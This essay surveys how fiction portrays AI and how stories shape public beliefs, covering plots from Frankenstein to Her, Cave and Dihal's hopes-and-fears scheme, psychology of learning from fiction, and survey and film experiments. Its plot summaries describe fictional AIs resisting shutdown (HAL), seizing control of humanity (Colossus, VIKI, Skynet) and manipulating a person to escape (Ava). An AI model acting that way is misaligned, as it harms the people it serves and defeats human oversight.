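# How Fiction and Popular Culture Shape Expectations about AI

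## What stories have people told about intelligent machines?

Artificial intelligence (AI) means computer systems that do things that normally take human intelligence, such as recognising speech, translating or making decisions. *Scary Robots*, a survey of the British public by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, gave respondents roughly this definition. The name dates from 1955, but the idea is far older. In Homer's *Iliad*, from around the eighth century BCE, the smith god Hephaestus has golden servants with minds and voices of their own. The AI that people now talk to is usually a chatbot built from a language model, a system that learns to predict text. Audiences who saw a talking computer at the cinema in 1968, or a robot assassin in 1984, had no such chatbot at home to compare it with.

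The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a 2018 report from Britain's national academy of sciences, argues that the public knows little about how AI works, and that people's expectations usually come from the applications they have used and the stories in circulation. How much those stories change people's minds is a separate and harder question. The stories fall into a handful of plots, which differ mainly in what the machine wants.

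An agent's final goal is what it pursues for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. A chess program captures a rook because that helps it win, and winning is its final goal. An AI system is misaligned when what it pursues differs from what its developers or users intend. Nearly every frightening machine in fiction is misaligned in this sense, though the mismatch arises in quite different ways from story to story.

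### Creations that turn on their makers

Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) is the model for the rebellion plot, although its creature is not a machine. Victor Frankenstein stitches a living creature together from corpses, then abandons it in disgust. The creature is strong, learns fast and speaks well, and it wants company. Victor denies it even a mate, and it kills his family and friends in revenge.

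Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot". In the play, a factory makes artificial workers who can do almost any human job and who, at first, want nothing. Then one of the factory's scientists alters some of them to be more like people. They come to resent their masters and kill every human but one man. Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022) point out in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* that Čapek's robots are biological rather than mechanical. Robot fiction thus took its founding plot from stories about living beings with a grievance.

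Stories about intelligent machines have carried a moral about pride since at least the Middle Ages. Medieval legend credited the scholars Roger Bacon and Robert Grosseteste with a bronze head that could answer any question. In such tales, something goes wrong and the head is destroyed, sometimes by a terrified layman. The Royal Society reads them as teaching that mortals should not meddle with this kind of power.

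Isaac Asimov, who began writing robot stories around 1940, was tired of plots in which artificial creations turn on their makers. He called the fear of this the "Frankenstein complex" and gave it to the human characters in his fiction, who distrust robots that have done them no harm. He later recalled deciding that no robot of his would "turn stupidly on his creator" just to act out the punishment of Faust once more. His robots instead follow the Three Laws of Robotics, which he first set out in full in the story "Runaround" (1942). The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with the first two.

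Asimov intended his Laws as a rather undramatic reply to Shelley and Čapek. He compared them to the rules behind any decent tool, which should be safe to use, do its job, and not fall apart while doing it. On this view, a murderous robot is a product of bad engineering.

He then spent decades writing about how the Laws go wrong. In "Runaround" two men on Mercury send a robot to fetch selenium from a pool. One of them gives the order casually, so the Second Law has only a weak effect. The robot is an expensive model, and its makers have strengthened the Third Law to protect it. The robot retreats from the danger near the pool, then follows the order again once it is further away, so it circles at the distance where the two Laws balance while the men run out of time. One of them finally walks into danger, because the First Law outranks the other two and the robot has to save him.

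In Isaac Asimov's "Little Lost Robot", people at a research base work in mild radiation that is reasonably safe for them but destroys robots, and the robots keep dying in needless attempts to rescue them. The makers therefore remove the part of the First Law that forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. But a robot with the shortened law could drop a heavy weight over someone's head, knowing that it could catch the weight, and then choose not to. Asimov later added a "Zeroth Law", which put the good of humanity above that of any single person. One of his robots admits that this law can't be applied in practice, because nobody can measure an injury to humanity as a whole.

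Osawa and colleagues call Asimov's Laws a narrative device, though readers sometimes take them for a serious safety proposal. Kanta Dihal, a researcher on AI in fiction, similarly says in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, "If Asimov's Laws worked perfectly there would be no story!" Osawa and colleagues observe that most of the stories in Asimov's collection *I, Robot* (1950) depend on behaviour that nobody could predict from the Laws alone.

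### Machines that follow orders into disaster

In Asimov's stories, robots usually malfunction in small ways, and someone fixes the problem by the end. Other writers also imagined obedient machines, but their stories don't end happily.

HAL 9000, the computer in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), runs every system on a spaceship bound for Jupiter. It converses, plays chess and reads lips. It wants the mission to succeed, and when the astronauts plan to disconnect it, it starts killing them. The film only partly explains HAL's reasons. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same year, mission control has ordered HAL to hide the purpose of the voyage from the crew, and HAL can't reconcile the secret with its duty to report truthfully. HAL therefore kills because its instructions conflict and it is threatened with disconnection, whereas Frankenstein's creature killed out of long-held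 resentment.

In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the United States gives a computer control of its nuclear missiles and the task of preventing war. Colossus links up with its Soviet counterpart and concludes that it must rule humanity to prevent war, which its control of the missiles allows it to do. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019), a paper that sorts real and imagined failures by type, describes the result as imprisoning humanity to end conflict. It finds the same goal in VIKI, the controlling computer of the film *I, Robot* (2004), and in the robots of Jack Williamson's novelette "With Folded Hands" (1947). Williamson's robots exist to serve people and guard them from harm. They do this so thoroughly that they soon forbid everything that carries a risk, including most of what makes life worth living.

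These are the purest cases of misalignment in popular stories. The machine follows its instructions almost literally, and its makers discover too late that they meant something else.

### Machines at war with humanity

The conflict in *The Terminator* (1984) is simpler. Skynet, a computer network built for defence, controls the American arsenal. It becomes self-aware, judges that all humans threaten its existence, and starts a nuclear war to get rid of them. Afterwards it makes machines to hunt the survivors. The most famous of these, the T-800, is an assassin with a metal skeleton under living skin, and its only goal is to kill its assigned target. In the 1991 sequel, the human resistance reprograms a T-800, which then protects a boy with the same single-mindedness.

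In *The Matrix* (1999), machines have won a war against humanity. They keep people in pods as a source of power and pacify them with a simulation of ordinary life at the end of the twentieth century.

The robot uprising is the most familiar of these plots. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* claims that most shows about AI failure develop the theme of *The Terminator*. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) objects that people now use "singularity", a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence far exceeds ours, to mean the robot uprising. According to the paper, this usage ignores the subtler machines of *2001* and *Ex Machina*, and it leads critics to attack a film plot and assume they have dealt with the scientific hypothesis.

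### Helpers and companions

Stories also include plenty of friendly machines, though they are easy to forget beside the hostile ones. Asimov's first robot, in a 1940 story, is a nursemaid. *Star Wars* has the plucky R2-D2 and the fussy translator C-3PO. Lieutenant Commander Data, an android officer in *Star Trek: The Next Generation* (1987–1994), calculates faster than any of his crewmates and is stronger than most of them. He has no emotions for most of the series, and he wants above all to become more human.

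The grandest helpers are the Minds in Iain M. Banks's *Culture* novels, which run the starships and artificial worlds of a galactic society that has done away with money and poverty. They are so much more intelligent than humans that the Culture's human citizens are closer to guests than to masters. The Minds mostly want life in the Culture to go well, with enough intrigue to keep themselves entertained. The Royal Society considers these books fiction's most sustained picture of government by benevolent AI.

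In some stories, people fall in love with artificial companions. In the Greek myth of Pygmalion, a sculptor marries a statue he made. In E.T.A. Hoffmann's story "The Sandman" (1816), a young man courts the beautiful Olimpia, learns that she is an automaton, and goes mad.

Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013) is a gentler version of this plot. Samantha is an operating system with a voice and no body. She can organise a man's life, compose music and talk with him well enough that he falls in love with her. At first she wants closeness and experience. Later she wants room to grow, and she turns out to be in love with hundreds of other users at the same time. Eventually she and the other operating systems leave. Of all the characters here, she is the most like a chatbot, because people know her only through conversation. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* classes the film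 among the least apocalyptic failures, since most of the people in it end up better off.

In Alex Garland's *Ex Machina* (2014), a robot named Ava wants to escape the house where her inventor keeps her. She is very good at reading faces and feelings. When the inventor brings in a young programmer to judge whether she has a mind like a person's, she lets him fall for her, uses him to escape, and leaves him locked inside. The film leaves open whether she ever felt anything for him.

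### Four hopes and the fears attached to them

Sorting by plot separates hopeful stories from frightening ones. Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality*, instead grouped the hopes and fears they found in 300 fictional and non-fictional works into four pairs. In each pair, the fear is what the hope becomes when people lose control of it.

| Hope | What people want from AI | Fear | What it turns into |
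|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | A much longer and healthier life | Inhumanity | A person loses their identity and becomes more machine than human |
| Ease | Freedom from work | Obsolescence | Machines make people redundant |
| Gratification | Pleasure, and desires fulfilled | Alienation | People prefer machines to one another |
| Dominance | Power over others, through better weapons and defence | Uprising | The power turns on the people who built it |

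The scheme explains much about the plots above. People build Skynet in the hope of dominance. *R.U.R.* opens with a promise of ease, and its humans have already become useless before the robots kill them. Samantha provides gratification, but alienation soon follows. The first pair rarely appears in stories about the famous robots and is more common in those about cyborgs and people who move their minds into computers.

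Cave and colleagues describe the four pairs as a framework for Anglophone Western narratives, so the pairs shouldn't be taken to describe how people everywhere imagine AI. The 300 works include both fiction and non-fiction, so the pairs reflect more than how novelists imagine it. They don't show how common each kind of story is. One part of the framework, the role of control, has outside support. An analysis presented at a Royal Society workshop used a dataset of more than 100,000 film subtitles, rather than reading and sorting works, and also found that control, or the loss of it, was a recurring motif in films about AI.

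While Cave and Dihal classified people's hopes and fears about intelligent machines, Osawa and colleagues classified the fictional machines themselves. They worked with seven specialists from Japan's association of science fiction writers, six critics and one writer, to choose 115 fictional AI systems. They described each system by nine characteristics and used statistical clustering to group them. The four resulting types were humanlike characters, intelligent machines, helpers such as vehicles and equipment, and infrastructure. Two axes, intelligence and humanity, were enough to map the types.

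### What the Royal Society found limiting

The Royal Society's report came from a joint project with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. Between May 2017 and May 2018, the project held four workshops with more than 150 participants, including AI researchers, literary scholars, journalists and policymakers. The participants had three main complaints about the dominant stories: they focus on bodies, they go to extremes, and they lack variety in who tells them and whom they are about.

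Fictional AI usually looks like a person, and the report offers three reasons. The first is that people consider themselves the most intelligent animals, so they picture any other intelligence in their own image, as they have long done with gods and angels. The second is that the machines often do human jobs, and the third is that films need actors. It is easy to sympathise with the robots in the television series *Westworld* because the viewer is watching human beings express human emotions. All this encourages anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human motives, feelings or reasoning to something that may not have them.

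Humanlike robots also have a sex and a skin colour, and both are fairly predictable. Male robots are muscular and aggressive, like the T-800, while female ones are conventionally beautiful, like Ava. The Royal Society objects that Ava's intelligence is judged by a man with no expertise whose main qualification is that he will be attracted to her. Stock pictures of robots tend to show a white plastic man with Caucasian features.

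Some stories are exceptions to the rule about bodies. In E.M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live inside a vast system that meets all their needs, and they worship it until it breaks down. The computer in Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966) runs on a mainframe and takes on male or female personalities as it likes. Ted Chiang's *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) is about people who raise digital creatures with animal bodies. The Japanese specialists' list also had a category for infrastructure. But they chose partly for diversity of intelligence, so their list is evidence that disembodied machines exist in fiction, but not of how often audiences encounter them.

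English-language stories about AI tend towards extremes, depicting either an end to disease and drudgery or the end of humanity. The report attributes this partly to the demands of storytelling, since a perfect world makes a dull story. Studios also have a financial reason to approve films that resemble earlier successes, which helps explain why *The Terminator* kept getting sequels. According to the report, these extremes draw attention away from less dramatic problems, such as biased decisions, loss of privacy and fragile digital infrastructure. Another concern in the report is that the same few kinds of people write the stories and appear in them. Its counter-example is Lynn Hershman Leeson's film *Conceiving Ada* (1997), in which the AI researcher is a woman and the AI takes the form of a dog and a bird.

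The report is a write-up of expert discussion and is not presented as a systematic review. Its remarks on bodies and extremes fit the famous films well enough, but working out what share of all AI fiction is humanoid or apocalyptic would require a proper count.

### The view from Japan

The report covers the English-speaking West, especially Britain, but notes that other countries have different stories. Japan is its main example. It contrasts the T-800, which British newspapers use to illustrate AI, with the Japanese equivalent, a podgy blue robot cat called Doraemon. In the long-running manga, Doraemon comes from the future to help a hapless boy called Nobita, but his gadgets usually cause trouble because of how Nobita uses them.

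Mighty Atom, known in English as Astro Boy, starred in a manga that ran from 1952 to 1968. His story starts much as Frankenstein's does. A scientist builds an artificial boy to replace his dead son, is disappointed in him and casts him off. But Mighty Atom grows up to defend humanity. *Tetsujin 28*, from 1956, has a giant robot with no will of its own. It obeys whoever holds its remote control, so the danger depends on who that is.

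The Royal Society uses examples like these to suggest that Japanese fiction shows AI less as a servant or slave and more often as a friend or a tool. These well-loved examples are enough to show that the usual English-language portrayal isn't universal, but not that Japanese stories portray AI as friendlier overall. Comparing the American characters R2-D2, Data and WALL-E with the rogue program that hacks human minds in *Ghost in the Shell* would give the opposite contrast. The report left a systematic comparison for future work.

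Later research has added detail without quite settling the point. The University of Tsukuba's *Human-AI Relationships in Fiction* summarises a 2026 study of films, animation, literature and games, in which AI characters range from simple tools through supporters and partners to agents with goals of their own. The study groups them by role rather than by country. *Imagining AI*, a collection Cave and Dihal later edited, goes country by country. It has separate chapters on French, Italian and German traditions, so even "the West" may be too broad a category to contrast with Japan.

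## How can a story change what someone believes about the real world?

Psychologists have mostly studied how stories change beliefs by using stories that have nothing to do with AI. Their participants, usually students, read about a kidnapping or a murder and then answer questions about the real world. The results describe how fiction affects people in general, so applying them to *The Terminator* requires a further inference.

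It also matters whether an experiment measures a change in factual beliefs, in how likely people think an event is, or in how they feel about something. A film about a killer shark might teach a viewer something false about sharks, convince her that attacks are common, or make her afraid to swim. These effects can occur separately. Plenty of people know that shark attacks are very rare and stay out of the water anyway. Similarly, someone can think a robot uprising is unlikely and still dislike robots.

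### Picking up false facts

Richard Gerrig and Deborah Prentice published an early experiment on this question in 1991, using a story called "The Kidnapping". Appel and Richter summarise the plot in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time* (2007). A radical group seizes a student named Brad, but his parents and friends turn out to have staged the kidnapping with an actor's help. In conversation, the characters make claims about the real world, half of them true and half false. One of the false claims is that most mental illness is contagious. Readers later judged whether such statements were true in reality, and they took longer to judge those that the story had got wrong.

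Hesitating over a statement isn't the same as believing it, but in 1997 Prentice, Gerrig and David Bailis found that readers of such stories also agreed more with the false claims, though only when the story took place at a university other than their own. Perhaps people check claims more carefully when they know the setting. Wheeler, Green and Brock ran three exact replications in *Fictional narratives change beliefs* (1999). Readers again accepted more of the false claims, but the effect of the setting didn't reappear.

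In three experiments reported in *Learning Facts From Fiction* (Marsh, Meade and Roediger, 2003), people read short stories containing true and false information about the world, then took a general knowledge test. They used what they had read to answer the questions, including the false information, and reading the stories repeatedly made the effect stronger. They knew that they were drawing on the stories, yet they also became more likely to think they had known the "facts" before the experiment. This happened even for wrong answers that people rarely give without having read the stories.

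Knowing the right answer beforehand does little to stop people from picking up errors from a story. In *Creating illusions of knowledge*, Fazio, Barber and colleagues asked people general knowledge questions two weeks before giving them stories with errors in them, such as the claim that Franklin invented the light bulb. On a later test, participants repeated errors from the stories even on questions they had originally answered correctly.

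Warning readers about errors in a story doesn't help much. Marsh and Fazio (2006), in *Learning errors from fiction*, told students that the stories might contain mistakes, but the students relied on the stories as much as they did without a warning. Having students press a key whenever they noticed an error reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Eslick, Fazio and Marsh (2011), in *Ironic Effects of Drawing Attention to Story Errors*, found that pointing out possible errors to readers didn't help.

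In *Reducing reliance on inaccurate information* (2013), Rapp, Hinze and colleagues gave 28 students a 19-page version of "The Kidnapping". In an earlier check, a separate group of students had picked the correct version of its claims about 92% of the time. The readers had to judge whether statements were true in everyday life, and they still made twice as many mistakes after reading a false claim as after reading a true one. Mistakes fell substantially only when Rapp and colleagues gave people the more demanding task of correcting the errors as they read, which few people do when watching a film.

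One explanation comes from the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who proposed that people initially accept a statement as part of understanding it, and that rejecting it takes extra effort. Someone who wants to know what happens next in a story has little reason to stop and make that effort.

However, these were mostly incidental remarks in realistic stories, and films about AI are often neither realistic nor subtle. *Meaning Through Fiction* (Appel, Krause and colleagues) describes a later experiment by Rapp's group in which readers used information from stories with fantastic settings, but relied on it less than on information from ordinary stories. Viewers may therefore be more likely to absorb a film's background assumptions about computers than its central invention.

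### Getting absorbed in the plot

Psychologists call absorption in a story "narrative transportation", and it can lower a person's resistance to what the story implies. Gerrig introduced the metaphor of a reader who travels into the story's world and temporarily loses touch with the real one. In 2000, Green and Brock published a questionnaire to measure transportation. In a shorter version, people rate six statements from 1 to 7. One is "The narrative affected me emotionally", and another is about whether readers could picture themselves at the scene.

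One of the stories Green and Brock used, "Murder at the Mall", is about a psychiatric patient who kills a little girl in a shopping centre. In their first experiment, with 97 readers, those who were more absorbed agreed more with beliefs that fitted the story, such as that psychiatric patients should have less freedom. In a second experiment, absorbed readers noticed fewer false notes in the text. Presenting the story as fact or as fiction generally made no difference. *The Problem of Evidence (2)*, a University of Cambridge post on how literature changes thinking, also highlights this result.

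Readers' existing beliefs might affect how absorbed they become in a story, rather than the reverse. A reader who already fears psychiatric patients may find a story about a dangerous one more gripping. Green and Brock tried to rule this out in a fourth experiment by giving some readers instructions that made it harder to get lost in the story. Those readers were less absorbed and also agreed less with the beliefs the story implied.

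In 2013, Riva Tukachinsky and Robert Tokunaga combined the results of many such studies and found an average correlation of 0.32 between transportation, or absorption in a story, and outcomes such as beliefs and attitudes. This is a moderate correlation, meaning that differences in absorption account for about a tenth of the variation in the outcome. As with Green and Brock's first experiment, much of this evidence doesn't show whether absorption changed people's beliefs or their existing beliefs affected how absorbed they became.

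Transportation, or getting lost in a story, doesn't inherently make readers more fearful. If the theory is right, a reader transported by a story about a kind robot should come away thinking better of robots. The experiments also mix attitudes, such as views on restricting psychiatric patients' freedom, with probability estimates, such as the chance of a stabbing in a shopping centre. A story could plausibly change one without the other.

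### Examples that come easily to mind

A third route affects judgments of probability. People often judge something likely because examples of it come easily to mind, a shortcut that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named availability. In one of their experiments, published in 1973, people listened to a list of 39 names, 19 belonging to famous people of one sex and 20 to less famous people of the other. Asked whether the list had more men or women, 80 of the 99 participants wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Those names were easier to remember, which made them seem more numerous.

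People seem to draw on films and novels when they imagine events they have not experienced themselves. In *Imagine this*, Yang, Park and colleagues (2025) asked 208 people to imagine themselves in a pandemic and then say what material they had used. Participants tested before the COVID-19 lockdown reported drawing on fiction, while those tested after it began reported drawing on their own lives. A second study of 248 people found the same pattern across a wider range of situations, such as getting stuck in a lift. Until recently, almost no one had any experience of intelligent machines to draw on.

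Yang and colleagues relied on people's own reports of where their mental images came from, and didn't test whether those images made a pandemic seem more likely. An older experiment by John Carroll did test whether imagining an event makes people expect it. Before the 1976 American presidential election, he asked people to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning, and they tended to expect the result they had imagined. No single experiment here tests the whole path from a film scene to a mental image to a higher estimate of probability.

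Vivid cases can also mislead more as time passes. Appel and Richter cite a 1994 study by Rhonda Gibson and Dolf Zillmann in which descriptions of individual carjackings distorted readers' picture of the crime more after a week than immediately after reading. The reports presented the incidents as real, but a film scene is at least as vivid as a newspaper report.

### Years of the same portrayals

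The experiments so far used one story or one imagined event. Cultivation theory is about how repeated exposure to the same media portrayals shapes people's beliefs about the world over years. George Gerbner and Larry Gross set it out in 1976, when American television showed far more violence than most viewers would ever encounter. They asked survey questions with one answer closer to official statistics and another closer to the world on television. Heavy viewers, who watched at least four hours a day, chose the television answer more often than people who watched two hours or less. For example, they were more likely to overestimate their own chances of being involved in violence.

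Paul Hirsch reanalysed data from the same national surveys in 1980 and found that the relationship between television viewing and fear nearly disappeared when he controlled for several viewer characteristics at once. People who never watched television were also more fearful than light viewers, which does not fit the theory well. Heavy viewers differ from light viewers in many ways, including age, income and time spent at home, and any of these could explain both the viewing and the fear.

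Later meta-analyses did find a small correlation between television viewing and people's beliefs. Michael Morgan and James Shanahan put the average at about 0.09 in 1997. In 2021, they and Erik Hermann analyzed five decades of studies and got about 0.11. On these figures, viewing accounts for roughly 1% of the differences between people's beliefs. Defenders of cultivation reply that comparing light and heavy viewers underestimates television's influence, because light viewers live among heavy viewers and pick up the same ideas from them. That could be true, but it is hard to test in a society where almost everyone watches.

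Total viewing time is also a crude measure, since someone who watches four hours of cookery programmes sees few murders. From around 1980, Robert Hawkins and Suzanne Pingree argued that researchers should look at what kind of programme people watch. In surveys in Austria and Germany, published in 2008, Markus Appel found that people who watched more fiction believed more strongly that the world is just and people get what they deserve, while people who watched more television overall tended to believe that the world is mean and frightening. Villains in fiction are usually punished, which may explain the link between fiction and belief in a just world.

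L.J. Shrum and colleagues connected cultivation with availability in 1998. They asked some people about their television viewing before having them estimate how common things like crime were. In that group, heavy viewers no longer gave higher estimates than light viewers. People apparently discounted their examples once they were reminded where those examples might have come from. Warnings failed in the experiments on false facts, so estimates of frequency may be easier to correct than mistaken facts.

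### Forgetting where a belief came from

Most experiments test people soon after they finish reading. Established theories of persuasion imply that any effect should then fade, because lasting belief change depends on thinking hard about the arguments, which readers of fiction rarely do. The theory of transportation implies that the effect may instead grow. Absorbed readers form vivid memories of the story but pay little attention to where each piece of information came from. At first they remember that a claim came from a novel and discount it, but later they may forget the source and keep the claim. Psychologists call this delayed increase in influence a sleeper effect.

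Appel and Richter tested these predictions on 81 people. Some read a story containing true and false claims about the world, while others read an unrelated control story. The researchers measured beliefs either immediately or two weeks later. The false claims had a large effect on beliefs immediately, and an even larger one in the group tested after two weeks. Readers were less sure of their beliefs immediately after the story, but their certainty was back to normal after two weeks. They had apparently come to treat the false claims as ordinary knowledge.

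The 81 people were split between two stories and two test dates, so each group had only about 20 members, and nobody's beliefs were measured at both times. Other findings also make it doubtful that a story's effects generally grow over time. In the experiments by Marsh and colleagues, the effects after a week were strongest for items that people had already answered in the first session, so practice at recalling the information matters too. Appel and colleagues tested viewers of a robot film twice, and the results after two weeks were almost the same as at first. Forgetting the source may not be the full explanation. *Memory of fictional information*, a theoretical paper from 2023, argues that keeping track of sources can't by itself account for how people separate fact from fiction in memory.

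Some evidence suggests that stories can have lasting effects outside the laboratory. Broadcasters in Africa, Asia and Latin America have made radio and television serials meant to promote literacy, women's rights or HIV prevention. Appel and Richter report that studies of these programmes suggest large and lasting effects, though the studies didn't use random assignment. Unlike most films about robots, these serials run for many episodes and are written to persuade.

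### What the routes predict for films about AI

If someone who has watched *2001*, *The Terminator*, *Her* and dozens of similar films has picked up factual beliefs from them, she should make mistakes that match particular films. She might believe, for instance, that a computer network becomes self-aware once it is large enough. Such mistakes should be more common for claims that characters make in passing in a realistic setting, and they should persist even if she knows the film is invented. To test this, researchers could add a false technical remark to one version of a film, show each version to a randomly assigned group, and quiz both groups some weeks later.

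Transportation theory predicts that attitude change depends on how absorbed a viewer was rather than how many films she saw. *Her* should make a talking operating system more appealing, and *The Terminator* should make military AI more frightening. Both effects should be weaker if she was distracted. The theory would be weakened if absorption made no difference, or if a warm film and a hostile one changed attitudes in the same direction.

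Availability should affect her estimates of probability, especially for events that make memorable scenes. She would overrate the chance of a robot army compared with a biased loan decision, which is much harder to picture. The effect should shrink if someone reminds her that her examples come from films, and probably as she gains experience of real AI systems. Availability needn't change how much she likes AI systems. Viewers in the robot film experiment likewise came away with a clearer idea of what care robots could do but were no more willing overall to use one.

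Cultivation theory predicts that whatever a viewer's films have in common will have a small, gradual effect on her beliefs, and her hours of science fiction should predict those beliefs better than her total viewing time. If the correlation is around 0.1, a survey needs nearly 800 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so a null result from 100 students would be weak evidence against an effect. Even in a large survey, a correlation may arise because people who already worry about machines, or already love them, choose to watch more science fiction.

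## Does science fiction make people fear AI, welcome it or misunderstand it?

Many people who work on AI suspect that films have given the public the wrong idea of it. The Royal Society warned in 2018 that exaggerated hopes and fears, along with the emphasis on humanoid robots, could misinform debate and affect research, funding and regulation. The experts whom Chubb and colleagues (2024) interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* blamed popular culture for polarising opinion and distracting people from what the technology can do now.

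These are opinions about the public, not measurements of it. *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (Pintér, 2026), a Hungarian review of research on science fiction, AI and robots, summarises media researcher Jenny Kitzinger's 2010 argument that science fiction gives scientists an alibi. Scientists can attribute people's worries about a technology to films and dismiss those worries without discussing them, even though nobody has established whether or how films caused them.

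### Whether viewers like AI less

*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) reports a nationally representative survey of 1,936 American adults from March 2020, 1,205 of whom were interviewed again about six months later. Each time, respondents said how far they supported developing AI, spending public money on AI research, and banning AI altogether. Averaging the three answers, with the last one reversed, gave a score from 0 (strongly opposed) to 4 (strongly supportive). In March, respondents also reported how often they watched science fiction, followed technology news, and talked about new technology with family, friends or colleagues.

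In March, people who watched more science fiction were not clearly more or less supportive of AI. Their viewing also didn't predict how their attitudes changed by the autumn. That second analysis covered about 1,000 people, enough for a reasonable chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1, which is roughly what cultivation research tends to find. Any overall link between watching science fiction and liking or disliking AI is therefore probably small.

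Brewer and colleagues found signs of two opposing effects, which an average close to zero can hide. Among people who regularly followed technology news, frequent science fiction viewers had a predicted score of 2.89 in the autumn, against 2.30 for people who rarely or never watched it. Among people who ignored technology news, the gap was only 0.07. Talking about technology had the opposite association. Frequent viewers who seldom talked about it had a predicted score of 2.65, compared with 1.77 for those who talked about it nearly every day. Talking made little difference among people who didn't watch science fiction.

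Brewer and colleagues suggest that the news, which mostly covered AI favourably in 2020, made fiction's friendly machines look plausible and its hostile ones exaggerated. People may have talked more about the hostile ones because they are more fun to discuss. Both explanations are guesses, since the researchers didn't ask which films people had seen or what they said about them. Interactions of this kind explained less than one percentage point of the variation in people's autumn attitudes. Based on the model's coefficients, the two patterns roughly cancel out for a viewer who both follows the news and talks about technology. Science fiction viewers in the survey supported AI only if they also followed technology news, but at least one later paper cites the survey as evidence that science fiction viewers support AI.

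Other researchers have found overall links, though not always in the same direction. Young and Carpenter (2018) found that people who watched more science fiction had more reservations about robotics. However, their study was about "killer robots", and someone can object to armed machines and still be happy with a translation program.

In February 2024, researchers asked 1,015 American adults about two technologies that don't exist yet, uploading human minds to computers and making other planets habitable. People who watched more science fiction were more supportive of both. Those who felt more immersed in it were more supportive of transforming planets and thought both technologies were more likely to become real. The researchers didn't measure attitudes to AI. Fiction about uploaded minds is often horrifying. Episodes of *Black Mirror* show digital copies of people imprisoned as servants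 or electrocuted again and again. If such stories influenced viewers, even the horrifying ones may have made mind uploading more attractive.

### Who chooses to watch

It is also possible that people who already like the idea of uploading their minds watch more science fiction. Viewers choose what they watch, and whatever leads them to choose it may also shape their opinions. This problem, called self-selection, affects every survey of this kind.

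Researchers can adjust only for differences they have measured. Brewer and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, race, education, income, politics, religious attendance, total television viewing, deference to scientists and reliance on technology. That list is thorough, but it leaves out, for example, a childhood fascination with computers, which could easily lead someone both to read a lot of science fiction and to think well of AI.

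Interviewing the same people twice helps to establish whether the viewing or the attitude came first. Because Brewer and colleagues controlled for each person's attitude in March 2020, a liking for AI at that point can't by itself explain a link between viewing and later change. But controlling for earlier attitudes also removes some of the influence they were looking for. A forty-year-old who has watched science fiction since childhood had probably absorbed most of its influence long before the first interview. Her first score already includes that influence, so her change over the next six months is a poor measure of it.

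Science fiction can also influence people who never watch the films. *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) quotes a student in Budapest who said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." If he is right, comparing viewers with non-viewers will underestimate the effect of science fiction, because both groups know the story of a robot uprising.

### Showing people a film

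Appel and colleagues avoided self-selection by randomly assigning 56 students to watch one of two feature films from 2012. In *Robot & Frank*, an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia befriends the robot that looks after him. The control film, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, is about journalists sent to interview the inventor of a time machine. It is also near-future science fiction, but without robots. None of the students had seen or heard of either film, and the two groups found their films almost equally absorbing.

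The students rated how clear an idea they had of robots that care for elderly people, how well such robots fitted their own principles, and whether they would use one. They did this after the film and again about 16 days later. On a five-point scale, those who had watched *Robot & Frank* scored one point higher for clarity, and the gap was almost the same at the second test.

They were not noticeably more willing to use a care robot. The difference was 0.16 points, with a margin of error of about half a point. An experiment this small could easily have missed a moderate increase in willingness or a slight decrease.

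Appel and colleagues nonetheless report that the film affected acceptance indirectly. Students with a clearer idea of care robots tended to feel that the robots fitted their principles, and those who did were more willing to use one. This argument is weaker because the researchers randomised only the film. A student who already liked robots would probably say that they fitted her principles and that she would use one, whichever film she saw. The questions also overlap, since one is about whether people are reluctant to imagine robots supporting the elderly and another is about whether they can imagine using one themselves. The random comparison is better evidence, and it showed no overall change in willingness.

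The gain in clarity is based on the students' ratings of their own idea of a care robot, and nobody checked whether that idea was correct. A film could make viewers confident in a clear but mistaken idea of what such a robot can do.

In two other experiments, people's feelings did differ. Mara and Appel (2015) gave some participants a short story about a robot and others an ordinary leaflet about it, and those who read the story found the robot less eerie. Bingaman and colleagues (2021) combined pictures of AI with short texts about it. Support for AI was highest among people who saw friendly robots with a text presenting AI as a source of social progress. It was lowest among those who saw villains such as Skynet, or Ultron from the *Avengers* films, with a text presenting AI as a Pandora's box. Looking at a picture of Skynet is very different from watching *The Terminator*, but the result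 fits the suggestion that people interpret fictional machines in light of what they hear about real ones.

Pintér reviewed English-language research published up to 2025 and concluded that science fiction gives people a frame of reference for thinking about AI and robots, but that its effect on the public isn't linear and depends heavily on context. Almost any result would fit the claim that the effect depends on context. The American studies make it somewhat more specific by suggesting that how the news presents AI is one context that matters.

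### What people picture

Brewer and colleagues also asked people for the first thing that came to mind when they thought about AI. Robots were by far the most common answer, given by 554 of the 1,936 respondents (29%). Only 11% mentioned something from science fiction, most often *The Terminator* or Skynet, with 35 mentions, while HAL had 10. Just 56 people, about 3%, mentioned a takeover or the end of the world.

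Frequent viewers of science fiction were more likely to name a fictional machine but no more likely to describe AI as dangerous. Naming one wasn't linked to support for AI either. So thinking of *The Terminator* first seems to be a poor predictor of whether someone wants to ban AI.

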